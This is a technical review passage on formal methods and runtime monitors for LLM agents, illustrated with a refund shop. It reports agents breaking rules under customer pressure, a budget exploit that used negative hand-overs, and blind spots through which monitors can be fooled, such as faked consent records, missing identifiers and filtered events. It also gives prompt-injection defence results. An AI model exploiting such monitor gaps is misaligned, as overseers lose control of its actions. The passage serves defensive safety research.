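Contracts let a designer avoid building the joint state space. A contract consists of an assumption $A$ about the rest of the system and a guarantee $G$ that the agent provides whenever the assumption holds. If $M$ is the set of the agent's possible behaviours, the agent fulfils the contract when

$$M \subseteq G \cup \overline{A},$$

so every behaviour either satisfies the guarantee or occurs where the assumption fails. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a refund example for a single agent. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds no more than the authorised limit. With ten agents, the shop could check each one alone and then check that the contracts fit together, instead of searching 10 billion joint states.

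Agents in a team often depend on each other to meet their obligations. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets every agent assume that all the others will do so. This can work for rules that forbid something, even though it looks circular, because if each agent meets its obligations for as long as the others have met theirs so far, no agent can be the first to fail. The paper's agents learn by trial and error and are not LLMs.

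Contracts would have exposed the mistake behind the double refund. Each agent guaranteed that it would never approve more than the balance it had read. Proving that the shop never refunds more than 100 dollars also requires each contract to assume that nobody changes the balance between the agent's read and its write. Each agent violates the other's assumption, so the contracts are incompatible.

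The method is also least developed for shared data. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines proved guarantees one module at a time and leaves shared resources to more general forms of composition. Its approach still makes changes easier to manage. If a payment provider changes its access policy, for example, the developer can trace which contracts relied on the old one.

A session type fixes the order and kind of messages in a conversation, such as "receive a request, send an approval or a refusal, then stop". In the multiparty version, the developer writes one protocol for the group and derives each participant's part from it, as in ZipperGen. A type checker can then check each program separately. Standard multiparty session types reject some protocols in which an agent does not learn which branch another agent chose. ZipperGen accepts them because it adds the messages that tell the agent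 about the choice.

A type checker can't examine an LLM, so a program around the model has to enforce the model's part of the protocol. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) does this for single agents by offering the model only the tools the protocol allows at that moment. For example, a refund agent would not get the refund tool until it had verified the customer's identity.

Sikaroudi tested the method on airline tasks in which simulated customers pressed the agent to skip a required confirmation. Without enforcement, an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 changed bookings without a clear "yes" in 29 of 128 runs. With enforcement it never did, but this follows from the design because the same test for "yes" unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The agent completed 105 tasks with enforcement and 112 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sikaroudi leaves protocols for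 several agents to future work.

Concordat already has a feature for teams that would help with the double refund. When an agent hands over work, it also hands over part of its budget for tokens and tool calls, and the library subtracts that part from the agent's own budget. The shop could divide the refundable balance in the same way and give each refund agent 50 dollars at the start. Neither agent would need to know what the other had done, and together they could not pay out more than 100 dollars under any interleaving. But neither could approve a 60-dollar refund alone, even if the other had spent nothing. The subtraction also has to be correct. In an early version of Concordat, an agent could increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount.

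## Enforcing rules while agents run

A runtime monitor checks only the sequence of events that occurs in a run. Adding agents gives it more events to process, but unlike a model checker, it doesn't have to search billions of joint states. The monitor can't establish anything about other runs, though, and it has to detect a violation early enough to stop it.

### Reading one event at a time

The automaton for "no payment before approval", which the shop used to check its workflow graph, also works as a monitor. When the payment agent proposes a payment, the monitor checks which state that event would put the automaton in. If the state is "violated", the monitor blocks the call before the payment tool runs.

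*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, a tool that builds such monitors for single agents. The developer writes a rule in a version of LTL for finite runs, and a standard construction turns it into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that obey the rule. The automaton takes only true-or-false inputs, so ordinary code first checks each tool call for conditions such as "this is a refund" and "the amount is at most 42 dollars".

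That code can also keep running totals. If "big" meant that the order's total had passed 100 dollars, the second of the two 75-dollar payments that got through would have needed approval.

After each event, a rule has one of four verdicts. It is broken for good if no continuation of the run could obey it, and it holds for good if no continuation could break it. Otherwise the verdict is provisional and depends on whether the run would obey the rule if it stopped now. An ordinary refund gives these verdicts:

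| Event | No payment before approval | Every request gets a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Holds so far | Broken so far |
| Approval | Holds for good | Broken so far |
| Payment | Holds for good | Broken so far |
| Reply | Holds for good | Holds so far |

If the payment had come before the approval, it would have permanently violated the first rule, so the monitor would have had a clear reason to block it. The second rule can never be permanently violated, because a reply could still come, or permanently satisfied, because the customer may write again. In a run without a fixed end, the monitor therefore never reaches a final verdict on this rule. Specialists call such rules non-monitorable.

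One solution is to wait until the session ends. ContrAgent then prompts the agent to do whatever is still outstanding, and counts the rule as broken if the agent doesn't. Another solution is to set a deadline. If the reply must be the agent's next action after a payment, any other action would permanently break the rule, so the monitor can block it, but it can't make the agent reply. A deadline in hours also needs a timer, because an inactive agent produces no events for the monitor to check.

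A monitor cannot leave the "violated" state once it enters it, so if it treats a refused payment as though it had happened, it will refuse every later payment too, including approved ones. ContrAgent removes refused calls from the trace it monitors. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, suggests keeping the attempt in an audit log but checking each new request against the actions that took effect.

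Ferrando also proves that such a gate prevents every forbidden effect under four conditions. Every action must pass through the gate, the gate must handle actions one at a time, it must reject every action that would break the rule, and a rejection or a failed check must block the action. If the gate handled several actions at once, it could still let through the double refund from the previous section.

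### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

Many rules concern a single action and don't need an automaton. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for them. (This team is different from the two led by a Wang in earlier sections.) One of their examples is a rule for bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
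end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before each transfer, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the agent pauses until the user allows or stops the transfer. A rule can also end the run, carry out a preset action or prompt the LLM to reconsider. The refund shop could write a rule with a payment as the trigger, an amount over 100 dollars as the condition and a question to the manager as the response.

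Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on single agents in three domains. In the first, they used 750 prompts in 25 categories to ask a coding agent for risky programs. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

AgentSpec caught over 90% of unsafe code, according to the paper's headline result. The rate calculated from its counts is 79%, or 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw the prompt had asked for.

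In the second domain, an agent controlled a household robot. It completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. Its completion rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%, a side effect discussed in a later section. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks.

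The third domain was driving. The Apollo driving software had broken traffic laws in eight scenarios, and with the rules switched on, it obeyed those laws in every run. This adds little evidence about LLM agents, because Apollo is conventional driving software and the rules came from an earlier project on the same scenarios.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the code and household tests by hand from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the results show that rules can stop hazards somebody has already thought of. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. One of o1's household rules banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

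The checks take very little time. Loading a rule took 1.4 milliseconds. Evaluating the conditions took 2.8 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs averaged about 10 seconds. These figures exclude the time a person needs to answer a question, which will usually be far longer.

AgentSpec's language has no words for "before" or "until". To forbid payment before approval, a developer would have to write a Python function that searches the run's history. This can work, but the rule then exists only as program code. ContrAgent can test a whole library of rules for conflicts because its rules are written as formulas.

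### Agent-C: generating another action

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, whose language for writing rules includes "before" and "after". Its rules can also look up facts in the tools' data. For example, one rule for a shop lets an agent open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

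When the LLM proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of the run. It then passes the record $\tau$ and the rules $\Psi$ to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The solver tests whether

$$\tau \land \Psi$$

is satisfiable, meaning that at least one continuation of the run would obey all the rules. If so, the tool runs. If not, the call would break the rules for good, so Agent-C discards it and has the LLM generate another.

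With an open-weight model, Agent-C can return to the point where the model began writing the tool's name and continue from there. With a closed model, Agent-C lacks some of the token probabilities this requires and has to resend the whole prompt.

The LLM always supplies the replacement, since the solver only accepts or rejects calls. If the LLM uses up its attempts, it receives an error message and the run continues. If the solver reaches no answer within two minutes, the call also counts as forbidden, so a slow check can prevent a task from being completed but can't let a violation through.

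In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The agent's instructions forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

The main tests used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second LLM plays the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to obtain something forbidden. The table gives the results for GPT-5, where a task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules:

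| Tasks | Obeyed the rules, GPT-5 alone | Obeyed the rules, with Agent-C | Completed, GPT-5 alone | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (115) | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline (50) | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Retail, hostile customer (17) | 70.6% | 100% | – | – |
| Airline, hostile customer (17) | 78.4% | 100% | – | – |

Over all 199 tasks, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%. The original abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* also reports that GPT-5's task utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed within the rules, rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The conference abstract gives lower figures, 61.0% and 64.3%, which match the averages of the results in the table.

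Part of the increase may come from tasks that had counted as failures only because GPT-5 broke a rule while completing them. Agent-C can turn these into successes without making the agent better at the work.

The solver makes Agent-C slower than AgentSpec. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with neither. Some of the extra time may come from runs that continued longer after a rejected call.

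On the retail tasks, the same model obeyed the rules 84.1% of the time with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. It completed 37.4% of the tasks with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. On the airline tasks, it completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems. An AgentSpec condition can be almost any Python function, so the difference in compliance may partly reflect how they wrote those conditions.

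### What "100%" covers

A score of 100% means that no tool call broke a formula. The agent may still have broken the shop's policy if the formulas translate it incorrectly. In the retail test, the policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues print a condition that accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't test whether the card exists or belongs to the customer, so another rule or the refund tool would have to check that.

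Some rules require the customer's consent before the agent acts. Agent-C can't read consent from the conversation, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records it. If the agent called this tool after an unclear answer, the trace would show consent that the customer never gave, and the next action would pass the check. The score also leaves out everything the agent writes to the customer, such as a false promise of a refund.

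The guarantee also requires that no other process change the tools' data during a check. This assumption is reasonable for one agent working alone, but it fails for the two refund agents that share a balance.

Rules of the form "after this, do that" have a weaker guarantee. If the LLM tries to finish while a required action is still outstanding, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and the main theorem covers only runs that end without an error. A shop that must send a receipt after every payment would learn that a receipt is missing but would still have to send it.

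### A lost hand-off between three agents

AgentSpec, Agent-C and ContrAgent were all tested on single agents. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies a monitor to a small team of agents from a demonstration in Google's Agent Development Kit. One agent answers questions about the weather and passes greetings and farewells to two other agents, each with its own tool.

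The monitor, a Python package called Oroboro, reads the tool calls, including the call that transfers control from one agent to another. It checked three rules:

- After a transfer to the greeting agent, the next call must be the greeting tool, and the one after that must return control to the weather agent.
- The same holds for the farewell agent and its tool.
- After control returns to the weather agent, the next call must look up the weather or transfer control to one of the other two agents.

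Each rule specifies the next one or two calls, so the monitor can detect a violation almost at once. The rules also don't depend on the wording of the messages, which varies between runs even when the agents behave correctly.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles, the agents obeyed the rules in all ten runs. When Llama 3.2, a model small enough to run on a laptop, replaced it in the greeting and farewell agents, three of ten runs broke a rule. In the published example, the greeting agent greeted the user and then transferred control to itself instead of the weather agent. It told the user it had no access to current weather data. The monitor reported the wrong transfer at the third call and, at the fourth, the missing greeting after that transfer.

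When the user asked again, the team did find the weather, so a test that checked only the final answer would have missed the fault that the monitor found. The monitor only reported the fault and let the run continue.

Ten runs per version is too few to estimate a failure rate, and a difference between zero and three could be chance. The script contained no farewell, so the second rule probably never applied. The clearest finding is in the trace, where a hand-off went to the wrong agent. A developer could check the same rules after every model update to find such faults before customers do.

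### Rules about particular refunds

The rules for the weather team name tools but no data. The refund shop needs more than that. If a manager approves refund 17 and the agent pays refund 18, a monitor that reads only "approve" and "pay" will accept the payment. An earlier section suggested applying the rule to each refund number separately. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language that can express this directly:

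$$\forall r \in \text{refunds}(\tau):\ \varphi(r).$$

Here $\varphi(r)$ is the rule for refund $r$. The program collects every refund number in the trace $\tau$ and checks the rule for each. Before a tool call, it checks the trace up to and including that call. It checks "eventually" rules at the end of the run.

These rules can also connect an agent's answer to its evidence. Elkoussy and Perez required every name, file path and number in an answer about a software project to have appeared in a tool's output. With the default prompt, about half of the answers from Qwen3.5-397B were correct but broke this rule, which suggests that the model relied on its memory. The shop could similarly require every amount in a reply to a customer to come from the order record.

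An answer without names or numbers passes automatically because it contains nothing to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told the agents to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the improvement for the larger models came from refusals to answer.

They also tested how seven models respond to enforcement, using artificial tasks in which tools with neutral names perform simple arithmetic. A compliance score measured the weighted share of rules the agent obeyed. In the milder setting, the monitor blocked a forbidden call and sent a warning, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. This raised compliance for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.60 to 0.87, while Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 0.87 to 0.83.

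The stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. In the paper's results table, this setting had the lowest compliance of all the settings for three models (four according to the text). Once its run has ended, an agent can't complete the remaining required steps.

The models broke rules about the order of calls more often than any other kind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Each task's rules came from a single reference run, so they may also forbid some harmless orders, and a failed check doesn't necessarily mean the model made a mistake.

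AgentLTL checks one run at a time, so it can't express rules that compare runs. One example is "The customer's name must not affect the decision", because detecting a violation requires comparing the decisions for two customers with the same case. Elkoussy and Perez's rules also don't cover coordination between agents.

### What each monitor receives

Ferrando argues that one language doesn't have to express everything. His framework, AgenticRV, sends events from the same run to several monitors, each with its own language, and combines their verdicts.

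His example is an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident and sends out a report. A temporal monitor checks each repair with the rule

$$\text{repair} \Rightarrow O_{\le 6}\,\text{approval} \land O_{\le 3}\,\text{checkpoint},$$

where $O_{\le k}$ means "at most $k$ steps ago". So a repair needs a recent approval and an even more recent saved state of the system. The temporal monitor also rejects a report if other code has labelled it as secret, but it never receives the text. A second monitor reads the text and the destination of each report, but it receives no history.

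Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences of actions, without an LLM, that contained six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones:

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that went through | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Content monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden address and a secret report with the wrong label. The content monitor missed a repair without approval and another whose approval was too old. Because Ferrando designed the sequences so that each monitor would be needed, the table shows that the two can work together, but not how often real agents would get past either one.

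The framework adds about a millisecond to a tool call. A guarded call took 0.3 milliseconds without monitors and 1.2 milliseconds with eight. Those eight returned a verdict immediately, so monitors that run actual checks would add more time.

A more general result concerns the information a monitor receives. Let $\text{obs}(\tau)$ be what the monitor receives from a history $\tau$, and $b(\tau)$ the correct verdict. An exact monitor can exist only if

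$$\text{obs}(\tau) = \text{obs}(\tau') \ \Rightarrow\ b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

for all possible histories. If two histories look the same to the monitor but need different verdicts, it must get one of them wrong, whatever its language.

Ferrando demonstrated this with approvals and reports that reached the monitor through different software. When the events included the incident number, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Without the number, they allowed a report about one incident because of an approval for another. When the monitor received the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

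Removing even irrelevant events can change a monitor's verdict. The condition "at most six steps ago" counts only the steps the monitor receives, so filtering out routine events makes an old approval look recent. The shop should therefore decide what its monitor needs to receive before choosing a language, and it should give every event a refund number.

### From benchmarks to production

All these results come from benchmarks, demonstrations or scripted runs. ContrAgent has the broadest tests, including one that compares a monitor with the two simpler options open to a shop: putting the rules in the prompt, or having a second LLM check every action. The agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled 280 customer-service tasks from seven kinds of organisation:

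| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second LLM as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The simpler methods blocked most forbidden tasks but also stopped many permitted ones. The monitor benefited from the benchmark's structured procedures, which ContrAgent could convert into formulas. A shop may have only a policy in English, and would first have to solve the problem of translating it into formulas.

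False alarms matter more in production than in a benchmark, because most real requests are legitimate. The same rules, applied to recorded runs from 23 models, wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 models and at most 4.5% for the other four. At a 1% rate, a shop with 1,000 legitimate refunds a day would interrupt about ten of them.

A rule that looks harmless can also cause far more interruptions than its author expects. In another set of recorded runs, the written policies forbade an agent to message the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did this in 97% to 99% of the runs that reached the right result. Before a team lets a monitor block anything, it should test the monitor on past traces or have it only record violations for a while.

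ContrAgent's comparison of defences against malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs includes LlamaFirewall, Meta's guardrail for agents. Attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 47.7% of the time without a defence and 1.75% of the time with LlamaFirewall. With ContrAgent, the rate was 11.1% when the rules were written without knowledge of the attacks. It was 0.79% when the rules were learned from the attacks used in the test, so that figure can't be fairly compared with those for the other defences.

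The LlamaFirewall figure is also a benchmark result, and the comparison omits how many legitimate tasks the agent still completed with LlamaFirewall running. To judge a monitor in production, the shop would also need to know how many real violations the monitor stopped, how many legitimate refunds it delayed, and how often the manager overruled it.

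## Predicting violations and adapting the monitor

A monitor with fixed rules can block an unapproved payment when the payment agent proposes it, but by then another agent may already have promised the customer the money. A predictive monitor is meant to warn earlier, when a run enters a state that often preceded violations in past runs.

ProbGuard makes these predictions with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn the chain from recorded runs and intervene when the estimated probability of staying safe drops too low. (The tool was first called *Pro2Guard* (2025), and its team includes the three people behind AgentSpec.)

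### A chain for the refund shop

Suppose a refund is in a "normal" state while its paperwork is in order, and in a "risky" state when the payment agent has prepared a payment but nobody has recorded an approval. From the normal state, 20% of refunds become risky and the rest finish safely. From the risky state, 30% end in an unapproved payment, and the rest return to normal because the approval arrives. If $h_N$ and $h_R$ are the chances of eventual harm from the two states, then

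$$h_N = 0.2\,h_R, \qquad h_R = 0.3 + 0.7\,h_N.$$

Solving these equations gives $h_R = 0.3/0.86 \approx 35\%$ and $h_N \approx 7\%$. The chance of harm from the risky state is higher than 30% because a refund that returns to normal can become risky again.

ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe is below a threshold $\theta$, which the shop chooses. That chance is 93% in the normal state and 65% in the risky one. With $\theta = 0.7$, the monitor would intervene whenever a refund became risky. It would interrupt 200 out of 1,000 refunds, of which about 70 would have ended in an unapproved payment and 130 would have finished safely. With $\theta = 0.95$ it would interrupt every refund at the start, and with $\theta = 0.5$ it would never give an early warning.

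### Learning the chain from traces

An expert first chooses a set of true-or-false conditions, and each possible combination of their values is a state. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.

ProbGuard then collects traces of the agent and counts the transitions. If the agent was in state $i$ a total of $n_i$ times and moved from there to state $j$ in $n_{ij}$ of them, the estimated probability is

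$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$. The added 1 keeps a transition from getting a probability of zero only because it has not happened yet. If the shop had seen ten risky refunds and no unapproved payment, the estimated chance of one would be 1/12, or about 8%.

During a run, ProbGuard identifies the current state and looks up the chance that the run will stay safe from there. If the chance is too low, ProbGuard can stop the run or add a warning to the LLM's prompt. The warning contains the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that makes that state dangerous. For rules with a deadline, the state also includes a countdown.

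### The driving and household tests

The driving test used Apollo, the conventional driving software from the AgentSpec study. Wang and Wei learned a chain from 30 traces for each of seven scenarios and measured how long before a violation the first warning came. The table gives the average in seconds:

| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
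| Failing to stop at a red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Failing to stop at a red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Failing to stop at a red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Failing to yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False-alarm rate on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

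The headline result, a warning up to 15.84 seconds before the violation without false alarms, comes from the best scenario at the lowest threshold. In three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. A warning 0.01 seconds ahead is useless because each check takes about 0.1 seconds. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

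Wang and Wei also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an older monitor that measures how close the car's readings are to breaking a rule. With REDriver at its strictest setting and ProbGuard at its lowest threshold, REDriver warned earlier in three scenarios, ProbGuard warned earlier in two, and they tied in two. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is better.

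The household test is more relevant to LLM agents, although it used a single agent. GPT-4o mini controlled a simulated robot, and Wang and Wei again learned each chain from 30 traces:

| Response to a low chance of staying safe | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
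| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the LLM | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

According to the abstract, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and retained 80.4% of task completion. Both figures are relative to the agent without a monitor. The agent with warnings completed 47.7% of its tasks. A monitor that stopped the run instead had nearly the same completion rate (49.0%) but left about twice as many unsafe runs.

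Calculating a probability took 430 milliseconds, but ProbGuard can calculate the values for all states in advance. Looking up a value then took less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. The number of states can double with every condition the expert adds, so a detailed model needs more computation and more traces.

### What the statistical bound guarantees

Let $p$ be the true chance of staying safe and $\hat p$ the estimate from the chain. With enough traces, ProbGuard's learning procedure guarantees that

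$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true value with at least 95% probability. This doesn't mean that 95% of runs are safe or that the monitor catches 95% of violations.

For one safety property, Wang and Wei calculate that this guarantee takes between 185 and 1,016 traces. The lower number is also what a standard bound for estimating a proportion requires:

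$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{0.02} \approx 184.4.$$

By the same formula, the 30 traces in the experiments support only a margin of about 25 points. Wang and Wei acknowledge that this is too few for the guarantee and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. A stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once would take 530 to 100,000 traces for the household tasks and an impractical number for driving.

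Even the full guarantee may be too weak for the refund shop. With a margin of 10 percentage points, an estimated 7% chance of harm is compatible with a true chance of 17%. By the simple formula, reducing the margin to one point would take about 18,400 traces.

The bound also assumes that the chosen states include everything that affects the next step. Suppose a payment agent is more likely to pay without approval after two refused attempts. If the state doesn't record those attempts, the chain assigns the same average risk to the first and third attempts. More traces would make that average more precise but would not separate the two cases.

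### When the model, prompt or team changes

The traces must come from the same system that the monitor later checks, a condition similar to exchangeability in conformal prediction. If the shop changes the payment agent's prompt and refunds become risky 40% of the time instead of 20%, the true chance of harm from the normal state rises from 7% to 17%. ProbGuard would still report 7%, because it learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it.

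Replacing one agent in a team can also change the risk from the others. A slower reviewer would leave more refunds waiting for approval, so the payment agent would have more opportunities to pay too early. The shop would need new traces of the whole team, even though the payment agent had not changed.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measured how changing the agents' model affects a different kind of learned monitor. This monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step and raises an alarm when its prediction errors add up. When it was trained on agents using Qwen2.5 7B and applied to agents using Llama 3.1 8B on matched tasks and tools, its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it raised an alarm on 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The failure therefore came from the old calibration,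 not from a lack of useful signals in Llama's runs.

Checks that don't depend on learned behaviour transferred much better. One recomputed the total in an agent's answer from its tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made all the required calls. Without any changes for Llama, these checks caught all 110 failed runs and raised no alarm on the 10 successful ones. The shop's rule against payment before approval would also remain valid after a model update.

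Researchers also call a monitor "adaptive" if it updates its model during use, samples possible continuations and intervenes, or checks more closely as uncertainty rises. These mechanisms have different overheads, and a monitor may have one without the others.

### Updating the model during use

Koohestani (2025) proposes *AgentGuard*, which learns a model of the agent while it works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from its uncertain result. Every tool call updates the model's transition counts. A model checker periodically recalculates quantities such as the highest possible chance of success and the lowest expected number of steps, and the system can alert a person if one of them crosses a limit.

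Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a single LLM agent that fixes software bugs. AgentGuard could learn, for instance, that after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. A high expected number of steps could mean the agent is stuck in a loop. The work is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of how often the warnings are right or whether they help.

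Developers have to define the states by hand. Rechecking the whole model can take a lot of computation for complex agents, though the paper doesn't measure how much. The check runs in the background, so it doesn't have to delay the agent, but an action might finish before its warning arrives.

The highest and lowest possible chances of failure can differ from the actual chance. Suppose a refund fails 10% of the time if the agent looks up the order and 60% of the time if it guesses. The lowest possible chance of failure is 10%, even if the agent always guesses. A limit on this value would trigger an alarm only when even the agent's best options were too risky. To estimate the actual chance, the shop should include how often the agent makes each choice, as ProbGuard's chain does.

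A follow-up paper, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026), uses a decision tree to define the states automatically. The tree groups situations by which tool the agent tends to call next, and the system periodically rebuilds its model from newer traces. It can also flag runs that were unlikely under the model. The evaluation used 1,000 generated traces of ordinary file operations and 1,000 with planted anomalies. The system detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but checks on that balance also caused many false alarms. The paper doesn't give the rates.

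### Sampling possible continuations and intervening

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) predicts violations by having the agent's own model generate several possible continuations. Its method, TRAC, first uses an LLM or ordinary code to label which relevant events have happened. It then rewrites each LTL rule after every step to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, once an approval has happened, the rule "no payment before approval" requires nothing more.

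The predictive version samples continuations up to three steps ahead and counts how many would break a rule. If the share is too high, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

- It samples five outputs and selects the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the remaining requirement to the prompt in plain English.
- It takes the next output from a model that has instructions to obey the rules but not to complete the task.

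Alamdari and colleagues tested this on single agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked in a text game or carried out simulated science experiments, with 40 runs for each method. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. The best intervention differed between combinations, so a developer would have to find out which one works for their agent. Choosing the best of three results makes it more likely that an improvement is due to chance.

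Separate tests on recorded runs give good support for dividing the work between the LLM and the formal rules. With small models only labelling events, TRAC found violations at least as well as the largest models did when they judged whole runs alone. In artificial traces with up to 1,000 steps between two related events, LLM judges became less accurate as the gap grew. Frontier models handled a simple rule well but lost accuracy in the same way on a complex one.

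Prediction adds many model calls. If TRAC sampled five continuations of three steps, it would need 15 extra outputs before each action, plus any calls to label them. A small sample can also miss a real risk. In the invented refund chain, the chance of an unapproved payment within three steps, starting from the normal state, is 6%, so 73% of the time none of the five sampled continuations would include one.

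This method has an advantage over ProbGuard after a model update because it samples from the new model and needs no old traces. It also doesn't carry out the sampled actions, so the shop would not issue any refunds during prediction. But after the first sampled step, the continuation contains no new replies from tools or customers, so the monitor could miss a violation that happens only after an unexpected database result.

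### Checking more when uncertainty rises

HASSUM, the system that Knowlton and colleagues built around semantic entropy and semantic density, changes how much it checks instead of changing a model of the agent's behaviour. It is a real, hierarchical multi-agent system. For every reply, HASSUM draws four more samples and measures how well they agree. The orchestrator accepts the reply if semantic density is at least 0.8 and semantic entropy is at most 1.1. Otherwise, it can ask again, choose another agent or consult several agents at once, up to a fixed number of rounds.

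The workers were mostly small open models, and the orchestrator was Gemini 2.0 or 2.5 Flash. Knowlton and colleagues compared HASSUM with the same system without uncertainty scores:

| Task | Accuracy without uncertainty scores | Accuracy with HASSUM |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19% | 41% |
| JailbreakBench (refusing harmful requests) | 25% | 61% |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 70% | 78% |
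| IFBench (following instructions) | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR (long deductions) | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro Law | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue (combining several facts) | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 68% | 54% |

The extra checking helped most when the workers gave vague or unstable answers. On questions that require combining several facts, it lowered accuracy by 10 and 14 points, because the agents often repeated the same mistaken reasoning and changed correct answers. The refund shop's policy research resembles these questions, so when the uncertainty score is high, the system should probably consult a new source or a person, not just try again.

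One StrategyQA question was whether the founder of the University of Pittsburgh had much in common with the television judge Judith Sheindlin. In a run that used only semantic density, a worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder, and its reply scored 0.65. The orchestrator queried the worker again and got another wrong answer based on the same kind of mistake. It accepted this answer because the score was 0.803, just above the threshold.

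The entropy threshold is also quite permissive. If HASSUM calculates entropy over five replies that split two, two and one among three meanings, the entropy is 1.05, which passes. Semantic density then has to detect the problem. In an ablation on StrategyQA, using the two measures together improved accuracy, but using either one alone gave worse results than using no uncertainty scores.

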